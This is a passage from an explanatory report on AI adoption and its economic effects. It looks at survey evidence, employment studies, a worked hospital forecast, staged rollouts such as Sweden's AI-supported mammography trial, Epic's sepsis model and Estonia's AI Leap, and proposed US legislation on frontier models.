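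Weighting therefore explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the Census data show adoption rates of 50% to 70% among larger firms in the industries that use AI most. This suggests that much of the difference between the two surveys comes from which firms answer them. Allen treats the executives' figure as a good upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work.

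Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did, according to TechInformed (2026), which summarises a government working paper. The paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Predicting adoption six months ahead seems much easier than predicting its effects.

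### Firms that have rebuilt work around it

The older cases suggest that this measure matters most, because cotton mills that converted fully to electricity gained more than those that converted partly. It is also the newest measure, since the Census Bureau added questions about training, workflow and technology investment in November 2025 (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Haltiwanger says it is still hard to know what to ask about organisational change.

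Early answers suggest that few firms have gone far with AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI had it help staff with tasks they already did. Job cuts because of AI were rare, at 2%, but Haltiwanger reports that the firms cutting jobs tended to be the ones making large organisational changes. In the team's regressions, using AI across business functions and investing in operations were associated with falling employment. Individual workers' use of AI was not, after accounting for those two factors.

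A firm in trouble may reorganise and cut staff whether or not it uses AI, so we can't conclude from the regressions that reorganising around AI causes job losses. If it does, the share of adults who use AI (62%) is a poor guide to job losses, and forecasters should watch the small group of firms that are redesigning work.

### Early effects on jobs

The most precise evidence on workers comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed especially useful, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not.

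Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots' effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for workers whose employers had invested in chatbots.

About 8% of users in workplaces without any employer initiative had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output, compared with about 17% where employers took an active part. Users were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

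Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of a productivity J-curve, with heavy investment that has not yet raised productivity. Their data cannot show whether it will. The data end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots that are now two years old but not the systems that have since become able to carry out long tasks alone. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that reached both groups, such as a general fall in the wages of people who write for a living.

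The evidence for harm is strongest for young Americans. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering millions of workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19% relative to the rest, a gap that had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the paper found no widespread job losses across the economy.

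Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so the burden seems to fall on different people than it did in the telephone exchanges, where older operators lost the most and young women found other work. Some young Americans may also have found work in less exposed occupations. If so, the 19% overstates the damage, because each person who switched lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one.

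The team describes its results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data do. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms.

Young Danes' employment also fell in occupations exposed to AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Something other than AI may therefore explain the decline there. Alternatively, employers who had not adopted AI may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer. Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that had not would miss this effect.

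*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed American occupations after ChatGPT's release. But a review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other work that found less hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain. The total effect on employment has probably been small so far, though the effect on people starting their careers may not be.

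### Do the old lags still apply?

The small effects of AI four years after ChatGPT fit the expectation that it will follow the electric motor, but they are also compatible with a sudden change once AI becomes capable enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasts for the research organisation RAND, uses the term "diffusion crux" for the disagreement about how quickly AI would change the economy once it could do most valuable work at least as well as people.

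People who expect slow change point to regulation, legal liability, the need for new infrastructure and opposition from workers. They think chatbot sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply AI has entered the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) broadly share this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace.

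Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They do not treat these delays as fixed, and they want researchers to ask whether trials could be made faster. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a widening gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

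People who expect rapid change accept that electrification took decades but do not think it is a good guide to AI. They argue that, unlike a motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system might learn how an organisation works, adapt to it and remove the obstacles to its own use, and that competition would push organisations to let it. On this view, today's productivity figures are weak evidence of what more capable systems will do.

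Earlier cases help show which delays a capable AI system could shorten. Some came from a shortage of skill, such as when American hospitals all needed experienced people to install record systems at the same time. The AI could do much of that preparation far faster, and there would be no shortage of copies of it.

In other failures, such as Spokane's lost orders and the launch of Phoenix, someone already had the necessary knowledge. More intelligence would not have helped much unless those people had been willing to share what they knew or act on it. AI use today fits this distinction. Bick and colleagues found that only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61% that a standard measure of exposure predicts, and they point to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors.

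New firms could adopt AI without having to persuade reluctant managers, much as most new cotton mills started with electricity while older ones waited. Haltiwanger sees a surge in new American businesses, many of them one-person firms that may be using AI in place of support staff. Online shops are easy to open, so retail could change quickly. Opening a hospital takes licences, buildings and staff, so change there will probably be slower, whatever AI can do.

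Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence from current systems can settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it. Experts' estimates of the lag are also too unstable to base a forecast on. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 and to automate all jobs by 2116, a lag of 69 years. The survey a year earlier had implied a lag of 104 years, so the estimate fell by a third in one year.

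### A forecast for one hospital

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 doctors and nurses buys an AI assistant that drafts notes, answers clinical questions and suggests orders. The vendor promises to save each of them half an hour a day. Over 220 working days a year, that would be 110,000 hours, or about 6% of their working time. These figures are invented, but the method uses the earlier evidence.

A forecast should start from how many people use the tool, since unused licences save no time. In the Danish survey, about 7% of workers used chatbots daily where employers did nothing to encourage them, compared with 28% where employers combined encouragement, their own chatbots and training. At the hospital, those shares would mean 70 to 280 daily users and savings of 7,700 to 30,800 hours a year.

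The Danish figures come mostly from office jobs, and the employers who encouraged chatbots may already have had keener staff. AI use also varies widely among hospital staff. Two-thirds of American physicians used some AI tool in 2024, while Bick and colleagues put use among licensed practical nurses at about 10%. The half hour saved is also doubtful. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

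The size of the early dip depends on how a hospital introduces the tool. Suppose staff use climbs steadily through the first year and then levels off. A hospital that only buys licences loses 2 hours per person while staff work out what the tool does. One that prepares properly spends 20 hours per person on training, testing and redesigning the work.

| | Buys licences only | Pays for preparation |
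|---|---|---|
| Daily users after the first year | 70 | 280 |
| Hours spent learning and preparing | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Net hours saved in year 1 | 1,850 | −4,600 |
| Net hours saved in year 2 | 7,700 | 30,800 |

After one year, the hospital that prepared looks worse, so a forecast with only a first-year figure would mislead the board. A forecast of a later recovery needs a date, and here the recovery should appear in the second year. If it does not, the forecaster should conclude that the tool or the preparation was poor.

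Harms need a separate forecast, covering how soon anyone would see them and whether the hospital could undo them. If the assistant suggests a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 uses and each daily user consults it ten times a day, the first case would arrive after about four days on average with 280 users, and after about two weeks with 70. A pharmacist would probably catch many of these doses, so the harm would be visible.

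If a tool made doctors slightly less likely to consider a rare disease, the harm would be much harder to detect, because each missed diagnosis would look like ordinary bad luck. Forecasters should expect that kind of harm to last for years and should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that the tool is safe.

The hospital can stop using the assistant in a day if staff still know how to write notes and check doses themselves. If the hospital has cut the clerical staff who used to do this work, going back could take years, as it did in Canada after the government eliminated its pay advisers' jobs. So the forecaster should look at the staffing plan as well as the software contract.

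The forecaster can choose between the table's columns by checking what the budget pays for after the launch. A promise of training is weak evidence of good implementation, since Peru trained many teachers and their lessons barely changed. A salary for someone whose job is to make the tool work is much better evidence, since full-time supervisors helped Khan Academy work in Uttar Pradesh. If the hospital has signed a contract and funded nothing else, the forecaster might put a 70% chance on the first column and 30% on the second. The expected saving in the second year is then about 14,600 hours, or 0.8% of working time.

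The last step is to widen the range, and past planning errors give a rough idea of how much. Canada's plan for its pay advisers' workload was off by a factor of about two and a half, as was Britain's estimate of how many Universal Credit claimants would prove their identity online. Britain's estimate of how many households would fail to claim was off by a factor of seven.

Dividing the lower estimate for the hospital by two and a half gives about 3,000 hours a year. The upper estimate should also be raised because the assistant will probably improve, and multiplying it by the same factor gives 77,000 hours. The forecast is therefore a saving of 0.2% to 4.4% of working time, with some chance of a loss if the hospital abandons the tool. That range is wide, but the saving the vendor promised still falls outside it.

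Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to prepare for several plausible futures, and to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. This hospital will be able to make the first such observation easily, by checking the assistant's logs within a few months to see whether daily use is heading for 70 people or 280.

### How far the older cases can be trusted

This procedure relies on a few rollouts that are well known because something dramatic happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 large computer projects fail badly, and that journalists and auditors write at length about 8 of the failures but only 2 of the other 90 projects. Then 80% of the well-documented projects are bad failures, although the true rate is 10%. The planning errors from Britain and Canada are skewed in the same way, so typical errors are probably smaller. Electricity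 has the opposite bias, because historians study it for its eventual success. The best protection against both biases is evidence from groups that were not chosen for their results, such as the schools in Peru's lottery or the 17 hospitals that switched their records on a single known date.

The cases also measure different things, including deaths, test scores, late payments and output per worker, so we cannot combine them into an average lag or a typical dip. The cases can suggest which questions to ask about AI, as in the hospital example, but a forecaster who claims that "technologies take 30 years" is relying on one or two famous examples.

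AI also changes while people are adopting it. The XO laptops that Peru's schools received in 2009 were much the same machines when they began to break in 2014, and a dial telephone worked the same way for decades. The maker of an AI assistant may replace the underlying model several times during one hospital's contract, so what staff have learned about its weaknesses may be out of date within months. A replacement can also introduce a fault everywhere at once, or remove one everywhere at once, which no one could do for leaded petrol.

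Social effects seem harder to forecast than the technology itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 description of what AI would be like in 2026, which was strikingly accurate about the technology but much less accurate about its social effects. The guide adds that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers.

These problems affect the newest evidence most. The Danish results cover the chatbots of 2024, and the 2025 programming trial tested tools that programmers have since replaced. A forecaster using either study should note which version of the technology it covers and give the study less weight with each new version.

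## What would a staged rollout of AI involve, and what speaks against it?

An organisation that cannot forecast AI's effects can introduce it in stages and measure the results along the way. Swedish researchers did this with software that helps radiologists look for breast cancer on mammograms. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals installed software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had tested it adequately.

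### Mammograms in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a trial that tested whether AI could safely reduce radiologists' workload. It ran at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme, from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's X-ray, a computer randomly assigned her images to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading.

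In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each set of images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The main danger was that a single reader would miss cancers, so the researchers set a minimum detection rate in advance. They would count the cancers found once 80,000 women had joined, and could halt the trial if AI-supported reading was finding only 3 per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. It was finding 6.1, and the trial continued. The minimum was low, since a rate of 3 per 1,000 would have meant missing about 80 cancers in the AI group that radiologists would normally have found. The check also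 came after three-quarters of the women had enrolled. Throughout the trial, the team monitored the share of women called back, to detect problems earlier.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

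| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (first 80,000) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists (first 80,000) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse and set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, so the upper end of the confidence interval is only just inside it. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do 44% less reading without missing many more cancers, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

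Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 60 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 under double reading, and some cancers of this kind never progress. AI-supported reading found about one more cancer per 1,000 women at screening, while cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or not at all.

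Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions and other parts of Europe have started to use AI in screening. At least one region, Värmland, did not wait for the trial. Sectra, which supplied its system, says in *AI frees up valuable time for radiologists in a Swedish healthcare region* that Värmland has used AI since 2022 to pick out low-risk images for a single reader. Clinics that adopt AI now may not get the trial's results, because all the trial's images came from one make of X-ray machine and were read at one centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

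### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a risk score for each patient from the record, and it can alert staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

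*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom staff had not already treated in time (Contagion, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*). In other outside tests, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

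University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the discrepancy partly by Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could raise the alarm after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Training staff would not have corrected either problem. A hospital could have found both without exposing patients to the model by testing it on past patients' records, as the Michigan team did.

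Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The hospitals kept the old version running silently so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at all four.

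| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The best threshold differs so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Even the 60% overstates the model's performance, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients were 30% of Michigan's cases, and the model cannot make reliable predictions for them. With them included, the model flagged about 42% of cases in advance.

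Most alerts are still false, and the study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, again before any outside test at several sites. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, almost three years after Epic had replaced it.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia prepared more for introducing AI in schools than the American hospitals did, but had a weaker check than the Swedish trial. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a national programme that began by giving every upper secondary teacher training and free access to ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. About 900 students tried a learning app between October and December, and all schools could use it from late January 2026. The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students.

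The programme built the app with OpenAI and the University of Tartu. It runs on ChatGPT but asks students questions instead of giving them a finished essay. The university is working with Stanford and OpenAI on a randomised trial of the app's effect on learning, so OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own technology. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts and 7,700 students had activated the app. Just under half of those students used it each week. These figures measure use, and students in Peru also used their laptops without any gain in learning.

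A student who took part in the programme interviewed 33 students and teachers at five schools between February and April. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, recounts that people at some schools could not create an account. AI Leap commissioned an independent assessment, which identified 12 risks, including heavier workloads for teachers and weaker relationships between teachers and students. The experts began work on 22 January 2026, just as students were getting access, so they could improve the programme but not advise on whether to start it.

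Eurydice, the European education information network, reports that Estonia's AI Leap is expanding to vocational schools in the 2026–27 school year. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* included this expansion in the original plan, before anyone could know whether the app helped students learn. The programme is phased and evaluated, but its timetable does not seem to depend on the evaluation. It has also been under pressure to go faster, and its director, Ivo Visak, said in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that some vocational school heads were almost cross at having to wait.

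### Choosing the stages

Good first uses of AI are those where errors show up quickly and do limited damage, and where staff can go back to working without it. The Swedish trial preserved that ability almost by accident. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so everyone stayed in practice at reading without AI.

"AI in schools" is too broad to be a single stage. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study with suggestive evidence that a little AI-supported maths practice might help struggling middle schoolers, and another in which an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades. Each use needs its own test, and few tests exist so far. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford SCALE, 2026) counts 52 studies able to show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Of the new studies on tools for students,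 only five took place in American schools.

Managers then have to choose what to measure, and easy measures can mislead them. An accurate sepsis score does not guarantee that anyone treats the patient sooner. Managers also have to keep measuring after a successful test. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely too much on AI once researchers have declared it safe. A trial that lasted less than two years could easily miss this.

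The people who can halt a rollout should not depend on its success, as the executives behind Canada's Phoenix pay system did. American hospitals usually decide for themselves whether to halt one, and many are poorly placed to do so. ONC, the federal health technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. University of Minnesota researchers found that 61% of the hospitals using such models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with less money and expertise tested less. A rule that only required each hospital to run its own checks would therefore be weakest where patients most needed it, and shared testing by a public body would probably work better.

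The length of each wait depends on how long harm takes to appear. The Swedish team had its safety results 17 months after the trial began, but the figures on interval cancers took 57 months because they required two years of follow-up. A health service could reasonably allow limited use after the first result and general use after the second.

A 57-month wait is awkward when developers update software every few months, because the version tested is old by the time the trial ends. Lång's team plans to store the trial's mammograms, run newer versions on them, and compare the results with the cancers doctors eventually found. This works for reading images because the image does not change in response to the software, but it would not work for a tutoring app, where a new version changes what students do next.

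### Approving a model and staging its use

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate the most capable AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the publication Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

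The FRONTIER Act goes the least far. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced it in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on matters such as outside audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Transformer notes that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

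Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

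Approval happens before anyone outside the company uses a model, and afterwards the company can release it to everyone at once. In a staged rollout, each expansion depends on what happened to the earlier users. Evaluators who run 1,000 test conversations would probably miss a dangerous answer that comes up once in 10,000, and so would a small pilot. A staged release gives someone a chance to notice such an answer before most people start using the model.

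Approval also tests a model without testing how well it works in each place that uses it. A national regulator could have approved version 2 of the sepsis model on its average accuracy without learning that each hospital needed a different threshold. But a staged rollout is a poor defence against a model that could help one malicious user do enormous damage, because that user might be in the first group. A government worried about such misuse needs tests before release, even if it also stages the rollout.

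The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release check constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also argues that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five leading developers.

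### What delay costs

The most obvious objection to staging is that people go without something useful while they wait. Going by the Swedish figures, for every 100,000 women screened, having two radiologists read the mammograms without AI takes about 92,000 more readings than screening with AI, nearly a year's work for one radiologist, and misses about 100 more cancers. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, Aaron Miri of Baptist Health in Florida says he regrets his health system's caution and that it should have moved faster where it had clear uses for AI.

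Waiting forgoes benefits only if a tool works, and nobody knows in advance which tools will. A hospital that delayed the first sepsis model until the Michigan test lost very little. Other executives in the same article regret buying tools before defining the problem or comparing the alternatives. Muhammad Siddiqui of Reid Health in Indiana says that starting with the problem has made his organisation "slower to start and faster to get real results". These are executives' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that careful stages save some of the time they take.

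Some stages last far longer than they need to. Karolinska Institutet (2026), the Swedish medical university, reports about 200 AI projects under way in the country's health care, most of them still limited to studies. A pilot without an end date lets managers appear to make progress without deciding anything. Setting the end date in advance, along with the results that will trigger expansion or stop the project, forces a decision, although it doesn't provide a budget for the next stage. The mammography researchers, for example, set the number of women, the length of follow-up and the acceptable margin before they knew the outcome.

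### Rivals who do not wait

A company that releases a model in stages may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that requires staged releases may fall behind others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US federal government has opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI out of concern that too many rules would discourage development.

This objection is weak for a screening clinic or a school. Skåne's patients lose nothing if Värmland's radiologists use AI first, and Skåne can learn from the results, as the United States learned about thalidomide from the countries that had approved it. The objection is much stronger for developers selling competing general-purpose models. A rule that applied to every company selling in a country would remove the disadvantage there, but not in markets abroad. Governments can also stage the use of AI without slowing research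 on it, though developers would still lose some revenue and some of what they learn from users. For the most capable models, fully answering the objection seems to require agreement between governments.

### Harms that only appear at scale

Small groups cannot reveal rare harms, and even a very large trial can be too small. If AI really reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, researchers would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, more than ten times as many as in the Swedish trial. Some effects appear only when adoption is widespread, so a pilot in one company cannot show what happens to wages when every company automates the same jobs.

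Researchers could look for rare harms by treating the expansion itself as a test. If health officials drew lots to decide which regions adopt AI reading first, researchers could compare hundreds of thousands of women, and the average region would wait no longer than in an ordinary rollout. Sweden's regions are choosing to adopt at different times, which allows a weaker version of this comparison. Staging only partly addresses harms that don't arise until nearly everyone uses a technology. Slowing the final stages would help, but reversing the rollout is hard by then.

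### Software that everyone can already use

A staged rollout assumes that someone controls who gets the technology. Before AI Leap gave Estonian students anything, between 64% and 90% of them were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation has announced trials for 2027 (*EEF launches three landmark studies*), but two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds already use AI to support their literacy and learning. In the United States, the New York and Los Angeles school districts moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms in 2026, while Miami-Dade gave Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

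Developers are best placed to stage the release of general-purpose models, for example by giving a restricted group access first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. They lose control over the rollout if they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it.

Schools and hospitals can still stage what they control, such as official accounts, connections to patient records, and whether a teacher may set work that requires AI. Estonia reasoned that students would use AI anyway, so schools should offer a version designed for learning. That is a sensible reason to move quickly, but students' own use of AI changes what a trial can show. If students in the comparison group use ordinary ChatGPT at home, the trial measures whether the school's app is better than ChatGPT, not whether students would learn more without AI. To address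 this, one of the English trials will have some pupils revise without AI, then test everyone unaided one to two weeks later.
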